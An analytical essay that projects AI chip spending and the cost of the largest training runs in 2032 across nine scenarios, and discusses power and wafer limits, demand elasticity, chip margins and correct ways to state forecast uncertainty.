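The table projects chip spending in three ways. The first row continues the 1.7× annual trend from $196 billion in 2025. The other two start from the higher estimate for 2027, based on Nvidia's guidance. The second row uses Kress's range for 2030, divided by 1.7 to 1.9 to remove spending on buildings, power and networks, and then grows 32–41% a year. The third applies Dean's slowdown to 1.25× a year after 2027, assuming a constant price per unit of chip area.

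| Path | 2027 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× a year throughout | $570 billion | $2.8 trillion | $8.0 trillion |
| Nvidia's guidance, then its 2030 range | $680 billion | $1.6–2.4 trillion | $2.7–4.7 trillion |
| Nvidia's guidance, then 1.25× a year | $680 billion | $1.3 trillion | $2.1 trillion |

The assumption in the first row cannot hold until 2032. Adding buildings and power to the $8.0 trillion of chips brings the total to about $14.5 trillion, or 45% of current US GDP. If a gigawatt of data centre still costs $50 billion, that money would build 290 GW in a single year, more than a fifth of the total US power capacity that Dean projects for 2027.

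The trend already looks doubtful for 2030, when it would require about 100 GW of new data centres a year. Nesov estimates from industry data that the world will add about 45 GW a year until then. Nvidia's range would need 60–80 GW a year, and Dean's slower growth about 47 GW. The power estimates therefore fit the bottom row best, though spending could rise further on the same power if chips cost more per gigawatt.

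The bottom row's forecast of $2.1 trillion for 2032 is still very large. With buildings and power, it would come to about $3.7 trillion, more than 3% of the world's current output.

Nesov's original projection, with budgets flat after 2028, implied about $98 billion of chips in 2032, which would be 1.2% of total spending in the first row and 5% in the third. A developer that keeps growing faster than the industry could spend either share on one run. A run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would need at least $240 billion of chips, or about 12% of total spending in the third row. A developer that bought a quarter of all the chips sold that year would have to use almost half of them for that run.

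## Nine scenarios for 2032

The cost of the largest training run in 2032 depends on its size and how much cheaper computation has become. Forecasts of run size differ by a factor of 200, and estimates of price-performance growth, compounded over seven years, differ by a factor of 5.5. Combining three run sizes with three growth rates gives nine possible costs, from $36 billion to $40 trillion.

All nine scenarios start from the Grok 4 example of mid-2025, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 120,000 H100s that cost $3.1 billion. They hold its 120-day duration, 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic constant until mid-2032. Prices are in 2025 dollars.

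The smallest run, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is Nesov's projection if budgets stop growing after 2028. The middle one, 3 × 10³⁰, extends Epoch AI's study of power, chips and data by two years. The largest, 4 × 10³¹, assumes the 5×-a-year trend continues to 2032. For price-performance growth, 1.49× a year is Epoch AI's central estimate, 1.66× is the top of its interval and 1.30× is the low end of the older estimates.

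### The calculation and the results

Take the middle run at the central rate. An H100 at $26,000 provides 3.85 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Seven years of growth at 1.49× multiply that by 1.49⁷, or 16.3, which gives 6.3 × 10¹¹. With 120 days equal to 10.4 million seconds,

cluster cost = 3 × 10³⁰ ÷ (0.4 × 10.4 million × 6.3 × 10¹¹) ≈ $1.15 trillion.

The run needs 3 × 10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10.4 million), or about 720 million H100-equivalents. At about $1,600 each by then, they would cost $1.15 trillion. Spending on the largest cluster would have to grow 2.3× a year to reach that from $3.1 billion in seven years.

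The table shows the cost of the chips in each scenario, with annual spending growth in brackets. The number of H100-equivalents depends only on the size of the run.

| Run in mid-2032 (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Price-performance 1.30× a year | 1.49× a year | 1.66× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁹ (slowdown) | 48 million | $200 billion (1.8×) | $77 billion (1.6×) | $36 billion (1.4×) |
| 3 × 10³⁰ (middle) | 720 million | $3.0 trillion (2.7×) | $1.2 trillion (2.3×) | $540 billion (2.1×) |
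| 4 × 10³¹ (5× a year) | 9.6 billion | $40 trillion (3.9×) | $15 trillion (3.4×) | $7.2 trillion (3.0×) |

### Which runs a developer could pay for

Large technology companies could afford the cost in any of the slowdown scenarios. Even $200 billion is less than the $220 billion that Amazon alone plans for capital spending in 2026. The required growth of 1.4× to 1.8× a year is no faster than the industry's recent pace. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

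The middle run is at the limit of what one company might afford. At the fastest rate of progress, its chips cost $540 billion, about twice the $278 billion that SpaceX plans to spend on data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. At the central rate they cost $1.15 trillion, about the most that the largest cloud companies together could spend in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion, which would leave those companies with a combined cash shortfall of about $163 billion. At the slowest rate the chips cost $3.0 trillion, compared with Fitzgerald's estimate of just over $2 trillion for the four companies' capital spending over their entire history.

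No plausible budget covers the largest run. Its cheapest version would cost $7.2 trillion, more than a fifth of current US GDP, and its most expensive version would cost more than all of it. There would also be too few chips. If the total grew 2.3× a year from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the world would have about 4.5 billion in mid-2032, less than half of what the run needs.

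The 5× trend becomes unaffordable well before 2032. At the central rate, the cluster it requires would cost about $120 billion in mid-2028, $400 billion in 2029 and $1.3 trillion in 2030. A forecaster who extends the trend seven years to 2032 therefore assumes at least two years of growth that nobody could pay for, unless AI has already transformed the economy. Growth of 5× a year for another two or three years would fit within existing budgets.

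Epoch AI estimates that once investment reaches about $300 billion, developers start to need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. For most of the middle and largest runs to happen by 2032, someone would have to commit that money by 2027 or 2028.

The growth rates in the table also assume that spending has been rising steadily since mid-2025. GPT-6 Astra's chips cost only about $4 billion in September 2026, so reaching $1.15 trillion by mid-2032 would take growth of about 2.7× a year from that point, instead of 2.3×.

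### What changes the costs

Based on Epoch AI's published chip prices and sales, the average dollar spent on AI chips in the second quarter of 2025 bought about twice the performance of a dollar spent on H100s, which were old chips by then. This is partly because the GB300's score includes its 4-bit speed. Compared with the H100, a Blackwell at $40,000 gives 1.6 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar, and Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times as much at the price Google pays its supplier.

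The table applies each change separately to the middle run at the central rate.

| Change | Cost of the middle run |
|---|---|
| None | $1.15 trillion |
| Start from a Blackwell at $40,000 | $710 billion |
| Start from a TPU v6e at Google's cost | $200 billion |
| Run for 240 days instead of 120 | $580 billion |
| Train in 8-bit instead of 16-bit | $580 billion |
| Include buildings, power and networks | $2.0–2.6 trillion |

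The first four changes lower every cost in the main table by the same factor, because their effects do not depend on run size or the rate of progress. The TPU figure assumes that Google's suppliers keep their prices this low and that TPUs improve as fast as the average chip. A 240-day run is realistic, since it is slightly shorter than the 8.6 months that Epoch AI considers the best length.

Starting from a Blackwell, running for 240 days and training in 8-bit together cut the run's chip cost by a factor of 6.5, to about $180 billion. A forecaster who chose the 1.66× rate because developers are moving to 8-bit has already counted the 8-bit gain. Even with all three changes, the largest run would cost $2.4 trillion in chips at the central rate. On the 5× trend, costs grow so fast that a 6.5-fold saving delays when money runs out by only about a year and a half.

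The all-in figure uses ratios of whole-site cost to chip cost in today's data centres, which range from 1.7 to 2.3. The 1.7 comes from the earlier comparison of whole sites with their chips. The 2.3 comes from a breakdown Nesov quotes in the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, in which Nvidia's GPUs for a gigawatt of data centre cost $22 billion, rising to $34 billion with the other computing equipment and about $50 billion with buildings and infrastructure.

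These ratios could be much too low for 2032. The cost of buildings and power depends on how much electricity the chips use, and chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more energy-efficient. As estimated earlier, a run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP lasting nine months in 8-bit would need 30–40 gigawatts. Doing the same work in 120 days in 16-bit would take 4.5 times as many chips, and therefore 135–180 gigawatts. At $16 billion per gigawatt, the buildings and infrastructure would cost $2.2–2.9 trillion, more than the chips.

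The middle run is therefore practical only if it is long and uses 8-bit arithmetic. Over 240 days it would need 34–45 gigawatts, about as much as Nesov thinks a leading developer could have in total by the end of 2030. At $16 billion per gigawatt, the buildings and infrastructure would cost $540–720 billion, three to four times the $180 billion cost of the chips.

### Smaller bills or larger runs

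A run of a given size costs 5.5 times as much at the slowest rate of chip progress as at the fastest. Faster progress reduces spending on chips only if developers want a run of a certain size and keep the savings.

Nesov assumes the opposite. When a commenter suggested that companies could build data centres more cheaply with their own chips, Nesov replied that the savings would go into more chips, so a $140 billion system would hold more computing power and still cost $140 billion. With a fixed budget, the rate of progress determines the size of the run:

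| Chip budget in 2032 | Run at 1.30× a year (FLOP) | Run at 1.49× a year | Run at 1.66× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 × 10³⁰ |
| $1 trillion | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 2.6 × 10³⁰ | 5.5 × 10³⁰ |

GPU demand depends heavily on whether the budget or the size of a run is fixed. If the budget is fixed, better price-performance makes the run larger but doesn't change how much money chipmakers receive. If the size is fixed, better price-performance lowers their revenue from that run.

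The slowdown run already assumes a fixed budget, because Nesov derived its 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP from a $140 billion system and growth of 1.4× a year after 2028. A different growth rate should therefore change the size of the run. Starting from 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, four years of growth give 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 1.30× a year, 2.5 × 10²⁹ at 1.49× and 3.8 × 10²⁹ at 1.66×.

Most real cases fall between the two assumptions and can be described with the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity bought by about 0.5%. If the elasticity e stays constant, run size changes in proportion to price⁻ᵉ and spending in proportion to price¹⁻ᵉ. Run size is therefore fixed when e is 0, and the budget is fixed when e is 1. When e is above 1, cheaper chips raise total spending. This effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who argued in the 1860s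 that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal use.

Suppose a developer would buy a $200 billion cluster for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if price-performance grew 1.30× a year. At 1.49×, computation in 2032 would be 2.6 times cheaper than the developer had expected, and at 1.66× it would be 5.5 times cheaper. The developer would then choose:

| Elasticity | Run at 1.49× a year (FLOP) | Chip cost | Run at 1.66× a year (FLOP) | Chip cost |
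|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed run size) | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | $77 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | $36 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | $124 billion | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | $85 billion |
| 1 (fixed budget) | 5.2 × 10²⁹ | $200 billion | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | $200 billion |
| 1.2 | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | $240 billion | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | $280 billion |

Nobody seems to have measured this elasticity for training runs. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, looked for an estimate for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most of AI training, and found none. The closest estimates they found were for rented cloud computers: 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud in 2013, 0.63 to 0.94 in a more recent study, and about 0.5 in another.

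The estimate of 1.2 comes from *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* (Jiang, Lee and Zomaya), which also found that companies buying or renting whole servers hardly responded to price. Buying servers is closer to what an AI developer does, but ordinary companies buy them to run a known amount of work, while a developer can always use more. For AI models, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run elasticity just above 1 and finds limited scope for a Jevons effect. That figure measures how customers choose among companies that offer the same model, so it includes switching between sellers, which does not increase total demand.

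The past growth of training runs does not show how strongly developers respond to prices. They bought more computation as it became cheaper, but their models also became more valuable, so they would have bought more even at constant prices. In 2026 they spent more although prices were rising. Caixin Global (2026) reported in March that Alibaba and Tencent were raising cloud prices, most sharply for advanced AI computing, where chips were scarce. With a price elasticity of 0.5, a 20% price rise would by itself shrink a run by 9% and raise spending on it by 10%.

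For the next few years, the fixed budget is probably the better assumption, because the large technology companies together already spend more than their operations generate. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports a November Bank of America survey of fund managers in which 52% expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more. A developer under this pressure will find a constant budget easier to defend than a growing one, and has little reason to cut its budget as chips get cheaper while its competitors are training larger models.

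If electric power limits the run instead, the fixed-size assumption fits better. If chips cost half as much but used the same power, a developer with 40 gigawatts would spend less but could not run more of them. The middle run comes close to that limit, so lower chip prices would probably reduce spending on it.

### Chipmakers' margins

Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* objected that computation per dollar also depends on chipmakers' profit margins. A forecaster who mistook a falling margin for technical progress would expect the gain to continue.

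Chips sell for far more than they cost to produce. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200, which is an H100 with more memory, cost $3,480. Its price data combine the two chips into one product that sells for $26,000. Epoch AI puts industry spending on components at $52 billion in 2025, while buyers paid $196 billion for chips, 3.8 times as much. If chips sold for the cost of their components, the middle run at the central rate would cost about $300 billion instead of $1.15 trillion.

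In the same discussion, the commenter estimated that price-performance would improve about 1.4× a year up to 2045 if AI did not transform the economy first. Speed per unit of chip area would grow about 1.25× a year, manufacturing costs would fall about 5% a year, and Nvidia's shrinking margin would add a single fourfold gain spread over the whole period. Over the seven years to 2032, the same figures give about 1.3× a year if the margin stays where it is and 1.6× if the whole fourfold gain arrives by then. Those rates are close to the slowest and fastest in the main table, so Nvidia's margin could account for a large part of the difference between the table's first and last columns.

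Nesov answered that Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre. Removing it entirely would cut the cost of the site by a factor of about 1.3, so the objection matters much more for forecasts of chip spending than for forecasts of run size under a fixed total budget.

### Counting wafers instead of dollars

The commenter proposed a formula without prices. With utilisation added, it is

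run size = peak speed per mm² of chip × mm² produced worldwide × share used for the run × utilisation × duration.

Until about 2028, the commenter used the same growth rates as Dean's forecast, which multiply to about 3.3× a year, close to Nesov's 3.55×. After that, the commenter assumed that the share would stop growing, while speed per area would grow 1.2× a year and production 1.3×, or 1.56× combined. Three years at the faster rate and four at the slower one, starting from Grok 4, give a run of 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2032, about half the size of the slowdown run.

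The formula can also be used to test the runs in the main table. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates total about 3.8 million advanced wafers worldwide in 2025, of which AI chips used about 10%. The wafers used for AI chips yielded about 13.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 35 each. If speed per unit of chip area grows 1.35× a year, a wafer in 2032 will yield about 290. The table compares the wafers each run needs with one year's output, assuming output grows either 15% a year, which was TSMC's planned expansion, or 30%, the commenter's rate for chip production after 2028.

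| Run in mid-2032 (FLOP) | Wafers needed | Share of 2032 output, at 15% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 170,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 3 × 10³⁰ | 2.5 million | 25% | 11% |
| 4 × 10³¹ | 34 million | 330% | 140% |

The largest run would need more advanced wafers than the world makes that year for all uses, including phones and laptops. Cutting Nvidia's prices would not help, because the limit is wafer production. Training for 240 days in 8-bit precision would cut the number of wafers needed to a quarter, which is still between 35% and 80% of world output.

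Nesov objected that one company's share of world chip production compares two unrelated quantities, so it is meaningful only when it approaches an extreme. The share is only 1–2% for the slowdown run, so we can infer little from it, but it is above 100% for the largest run, which rules that run out.

The test makes the middle run look more feasible than it is, because wafers did not limit AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that year, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Chipmakers can still take wafers from phone production, but they already use nearly all the memory and packaging and must wait for new factories to get more.

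## Expressing uncertainty about annual growth rates

The nine scenarios cover a wide range of run sizes and chip prices, but they have no probabilities attached. Forecasters usually express these with a median and an 80% interval. Suppose a forecaster's median for the largest training run in mid-2032 is 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 2 × 10²⁹ to 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, the smallest and largest runs in the scenarios. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of 200. To compare the interval with past trends, the forecaster has to convert it into a range of annual growth rates.

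### From a range for 2032 to a range for growth

The annual growth factor over seven years is the seventh root of the total growth:

annual growth factor = (run in 2032 ÷ run in 2025)^(1/7)

In orders of magnitude this is a simple division by seven. The table starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025.

| | Run in mid-2032 (FLOP) | Total growth | OOM over seven years | OOM per year | Annual growth |
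|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2 × 10²⁹ | 400× | 2.60 | 0.37 | 2.4× |
| Median | 3 × 10³⁰ | 6,000× | 3.78 | 0.54 | 3.5× |
| 90th percentile | 4 × 10³¹ | 80,000× | 4.90 | 0.70 | 5.0× |

The median forecast is therefore growth of 3.5× a year, with an 80% interval of 2.4× to 5.0×. The percentiles for run size convert directly to percentiles for growth because a larger run in 2032 always means faster growth. The median run size is near the middle of its interval, 1.2 OOM above the lower end and 1.1 OOM below the upper end.

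Annual growth rates depend on the starting point, so a forecaster has to state it. Measured from GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, the same 2032 forecast implies growth of 4.0× a year (2.5× to 6.2×). If Grok 4 used three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, median annual growth from 2025 falls from 3.5× to 3.0×.

### Averages and plus-or-minus ranges

Growth multiplies from year to year, so an ordinary average of annual growth rates overstates it. If runs grow 9× in one year and not at all in the next, they have grown 9× in two years, or 3× a year. The average of 9× and 1× is 5×, which would give 25× in two years. Averaging the percentages (800% and 0%) gives the same wrong result. The geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the growth factors and converting back, gives the correct 3×.

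Averaging the ends of an interval has the same effect. The average of 2.4× and 5.0× is 3.7× per year, which over seven years leads to 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 50% more than the median forecast.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, combined two estimates of how fast the compute used for AI was growing, 6.3× a year based on past models and 3.4× based on Dean's forecast. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at 4.1×. Averaging the logarithms with the same weights gives 4.0×, a difference that compounds to 17% over four years.

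The simulations add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the weighted average growth rate of 4.1× per year. The 6.3× estimate is more than four standard deviations above that average, so the simulations almost never use a growth rate that high, even though the estimate received a quarter of the weight. Using 6.3× in a quarter of the simulations and 3.4× in the rest would have preserved the disagreement between the two estimates.

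Plus-or-minus ranges also give the wrong lower bounds. Half the width of the 2032 interval is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, so "3 × 10³⁰ plus or minus 2 × 10³¹" includes runs of negative size. The error is smaller for annual growth but still matters. A range of 3.5× plus or minus 1.3 runs from 2.2× to 4.8×, and its low end leads to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2032 instead of the interval's lower bound of 2 × 10²⁹.

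An uncertainty range given in percentages is ambiguous. "Growth of 250%, plus or minus 50%" could mean 200% to 300%, or it could mean 250% plus or minus half of 250%, which is 125% to 375%. Compounded over seven years, the ends of the first range differ by a factor of 7.5 and those of the second by a factor of about 190. "3.5× a year, multiplied or divided by 1.46" has only one meaning and matches the interval.

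### Adding price-performance

Spending growth is run-size growth divided by price-performance growth. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction, so the median for spending growth is 0.54 − 0.17 = 0.37 OOM, or 2.3×, a year.

The spreads need more care, because the interval for run size is an 80% interval and the 1.36× to 1.66× for price-performance is a 90% interval. If both distributions are normal in logarithms, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median and a 90% interval extends 1.64. The standard deviation of annual growth is then 0.128 OOM for run size and 0.026 OOM for price-performance. If the two are independent, their variances add:

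√(0.128² + 0.026²) = 0.131 OOM

Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.28 gives an 80% interval of 0.17 OOM either side of the median, so spending grows 2.3× a year, with a range of 1.6× to 3.4×. Starting from the $3.1 billion cluster in the Grok 4 example, this growth leads to about $1.15 trillion of chips in 2032, with an interval of $76 billion to $17 trillion.

A common shortcut is to divide the lowest run growth by the highest price-performance growth for the low end, and the highest run growth by the lowest price-performance growth for the high end. The resulting range of 1.4× to 3.7× is too wide for an 80% interval because each end combines two unlikely values. It would contain the actual value almost 90% of the time.

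Run size accounts for 96% of the variance. If price-performance were certain to grow 1.49× a year, the interval for spending would still be 1.6× to 3.4× after rounding. A better run-size forecast would therefore narrow the range for spending more than a better price-performance forecast would.

Treating the two growth rates as independent is only an approximation. Cheaper chips let a developer train a larger run on the same budget, so the rates may rise and fall together. A positive correlation narrows the range for spending, because fast growth in run size then tends to come with cheaper computation. The correlation could also be negative if developers who want larger runs compete for scarce chips and push up prices, as they did in 2026.

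| Correlation | Annual spending growth (80% interval) | Chip cost in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5–3.5× | $59 billion–$22 trillion |
| 0 | 1.6–3.4× | $76 billion–$17 trillion |
| 0.5 | 1.6–3.3× | $100 billion–$13 trillion |
| 1 | 1.7–3.1× | $140 billion–$9 trillion |

Growth in run size and growth in price-performance are probably only weakly correlated. If developers set their budgets without regard to chip prices and spend all the savings on larger runs, the correlation is only about 0.2, because price-performance growth varies much less than run-size growth. A correlation of 0.5 would require something else that drives both, such as an AI boom that also speeds up chip design.

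### One unknown rate or a new surprise each year

So far the calculation has treated growth as a single unknown rate that holds for all seven years. But "2.4× to 5.0× a year" could also mean that each year's growth falls within that range independently of the others. Fast and slow years would then partly cancel, so the spread in logarithms would grow with the square root of the number of years instead of in proportion to it. The table shows how many times larger the top of the 80% interval is than the bottom.

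| Years ahead | One rate that persists | Half of the variance persists | New draw each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1× | 2.1× | 2.1× |
| 3 | 9.7× | 6.4× | 3.7× |
| 7 | 200× | 55× | 7.4× |

If a new growth rate were drawn each year, the 2032 interval would run from only 1.1 × 10³⁰ to 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The two readings give the same range for next year, but the widths of their 2032 ranges differ by a factor of 27, so a forecaster has to say which reading they mean.

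Most of the uncertainty about the growth of training runs seems to persist from year to year. Disappointing revenue, a shortage of power or a financing crisis would slow growth for years. Epoch AI measured a slowdown in the growth of chip sales after 2023, from 6× to 2.5× a year, and that slowdown has also lasted.

### How forecast errors grow

Real forecasts contain both kinds of error, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured their combined size. They collected yearly costs for 53 improving technologies, mostly chemicals but also transistors, hard disks and solar panels. For each technology, they made forecasts from past dates by estimating the trend from the previous five yearly changes and extending it. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with actual costs.

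Leaving aside a correction for short records, their formula for the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the typical size of a year's departure from the trend, in natural logarithms. The first term, τ, comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated trend, which repeats every year, so its contribution grows with the square of the horizon. With three yearly changes and a seven-year horizon, the terms are 7 and 16, so most of the squared error comes from not knowing the trend. With 18 yearly changes, they are 7 and 2.7.

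The forecast errors for the 53 technologies grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if each year's shock were independent. Years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another, and Farmer and Lafond fitted the errors well once they allowed for this. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

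Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. K was 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, a type of computer memory, but less than 0.1 for most of the chemicals. A straight line fitted to all the technologies gives K as 0.02 plus 0.76 times the annual rate of improvement in natural logarithms. For chips that improve 49% a year (0.40 in natural logarithms), K is 0.32. The record for chips is too short to test this estimate properly, but it is consistent with it. Performance per dollar improved 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025, and the standard deviation of those two changes is 0.31 in natural logarithms.

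The method suits price-performance better than run size. Farmer and Lafond forecast unit costs and noted that production seemed more likely to depart from steady exponential growth. Run size is closer to production, since it depends on how much developers choose to buy.

Researchers still use random-walk forecasts of this kind. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) applies them to wind turbines and counts how often actual costs fell below each percentile of the forecast. The forecasts were somewhat too high, but chance could explain the difference.

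### Confidence intervals and forecast intervals

The interval of 1.36× to 1.66× for price-performance is a confidence interval for a past trend, not a forecast for 2032. A confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown quantity, while a prediction interval is for a future value, which also depends on events that have not happened yet (Chatfield, 1998, *Prediction Intervals*). A prediction interval based on the same past data would therefore be wider.

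The table applies Farmer and Lafond's formula to price-performance over seven years, with all intervals restated at 80%.

| Data and method | Type of interval | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 quarters, fitted line | Confidence | 1.49× | 1.38–1.61× |
| Same 12 quarters, Farmer and Lafond's formula | Forecast | 1.49× | 1.1–2.0× |
| 18 years of Nvidia GPUs, same formula | Forecast | 1.41× | 1.2–1.7× |
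| 18 years, allowing for runs of good and bad years | Forecast | 1.41× | 1.1–1.7× |

The second row is rough because it treats 12 quarters as three yearly changes, fewer than Farmer and Lafond tested. But it widens the interval for spending growth only from 1.6–3.4× to 1.4–3.7×. Price-performance then accounts for about a third of the variance instead of 4%, so run size is still the larger source of uncertainty.

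The confidence interval is even less useful as a forecast of run size. If training compute kept growing at a rate within Epoch AI's 90% interval for past growth, 4× to 6× per year, the largest run in 2032 would use between 8 × 10³⁰ and 1.4 × 10³² FLOP. That whole range is above the median forecast of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, because the median takes into account that growth may slow.

Forecast intervals also tend to be too narrow. Chatfield reports that more than 5% of outcomes usually fall outside 95% intervals, mainly because forecasters fit a model to past data and then treat that model as true. In one test of neural networks on airline data, errors were typically about twice as large on new data as on the data used to fit the model.

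Chatfield cites David Draper's study of ten economic models that forecast the 1990 price of oil from data up to 1980. None of the ten forecast intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future within the chosen model, and the rest came from not knowing which model was right. An interval that included both sources of uncertainty would therefore have been about 2.2 times as wide. Forecasting growth in AI spending has a similar problem because nobody knows whether the 5× trend, the slowdown or something else is the right model.

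### The mean, the median and impossible outcomes

When a forecast spans several orders of magnitude, its mean is far above its median. If a cluster is equally likely to cost $100 billion or $10 trillion, the middle on a logarithmic scale is $1 trillion but the mean is about $5 trillion. For a distribution that is normal in logarithms,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. For the cost of the 2032 cluster σ is 2.1, so the mean is 9 times the median, or almost $11 trillion.

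Farmer and Lafond forecast the median because the mean depends on the estimated spread and keeps rising relative to the median as the horizon lengthens. Chatfield warns that when a forecast made in logarithms is converted back, the ends of its interval keep their probability, but the central forecast no longer equals the mean.

A chip supplier deciding how many factories to build may still want the mean, but 70% of this mean comes from outcomes that cannot happen, in which the chips cost more than current US GDP, about $32 trillion. The distribution assigns these outcomes a 6% probability.

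The limit has to apply to run size and price-performance together, because whether a given run is affordable depends on chip prices. Suppose no cluster can contain more than $2 trillion of chips, a quarter of world spending in 2032 under the highest of the earlier projections. Since the starting value is $3.1 billion, the annual growth of run size divided by that of price-performance cannot exceed 2.5×. Runs that grow 4× a year stay within the limit if price-performance grows 1.66× a year, but not if it grows 1.49×.

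There are two simple ways to apply the limit:

| Treatment | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $76 billion | $1.15 trillion | $17 trillion | $11 trillion |
| Spending stops at $2 trillion | $76 billion | $1.15 trillion | $2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| Discard combinations above $2 trillion | $44 billion | $380 billion | $1.4 trillion | $570 billion |

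Capping the cost at the limit leaves a 40% chance that the cluster costs exactly $2 trillion, which is hard to believe. Discarding the combinations that exceed the limit seems better, since a growth assumption that leads to an impossible cost was probably too high in the earlier years as well. Discarding them also lowers the forecast run size to a median of about 10³⁰ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 1.3 × 10²⁹ to 4 × 10³⁰. Because this method removes 40% of the original distribution, the result depends heavily on the choice of limit.

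### Scenarios in the model-count forecast

Some uncertainties are hard to express as a distribution. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses scenarios for these. It forecasts how many notable models, such as highly cited or record-setting ones, will have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

Three inputs differ between the scenarios. Epoch AI chose them because they are easy to interpret, rest on data and have a fairly large effect on the results:

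| Input in 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Result: models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

All three scenarios use the same probability distributions for price-performance, the length of training runs and the way compute is spread across models. Epoch AI's 80% band around each scenario reflects uncertainty in only these three inputs. The band around 235 models therefore doesn't account for the possibility that investment stalls at $30 billion, and treating it as the 80% interval for the whole forecast would badly understate the uncertainty.

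Separating the sources of uncertainty shows readers which disagreements matter. Epoch AI puts its uncertainty about investment in 2030 at a factor of about 300, compared with 3 to 10 for hardware efficiency and run length, although its low and high investment scenarios differ by a factor of only 33. But the scenarios have no probabilities, so calculating an overall 80% interval requires adding some.

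Kumar and Manning combine all their assumptions in one simulation. They forecast 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 81. A single forecast is easier to use than separate forecasts for different assumptions, but it doesn't show how much the interval depends on the weights they chose for those assumptions.

Epoch AI also limited the scenarios by their total power demand. For each one, it added up the compute of every model, which in the median case came to about five times that of the largest run, and calculated the power the chips would draw. The totals for 2030 were too high, so it cut the cost of the largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by about half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. Even after the cut, training in the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts, seven times the roughly 100 gigawatts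 that Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have. Epoch AI calls this scenario plausible but unlikely.

### A template for reporting a forecast

The template below uses the figures from the worked example, with the $2 trillion limit.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity, date and number format | FLOP in the largest training run of mid-2032, 16-bit |
| Starting point | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, itself an estimate |
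| Median and 80% interval | 10³⁰ FLOP (1.3 × 10²⁹ to 4 × 10³⁰) |
| Annual growth of run size | 3.0× (2.2× to 3.6×), averaged over seven years |
| Annual growth of chip spending | 2.0× (1.5× to 2.4×) |
| Chip cost in 2032 | Median $380 billion ($44 billion to $1.4 trillion), mean $570 billion |
| Type of uncertainty | One unknown rate for all seven years, independent of price-performance |
| Limit | No combination that costs more than $2 trillion in chips |
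| Held fixed | 120-day run, 40% utilisation |
| Left out | Error in the starting point, new shocks to chip prices |
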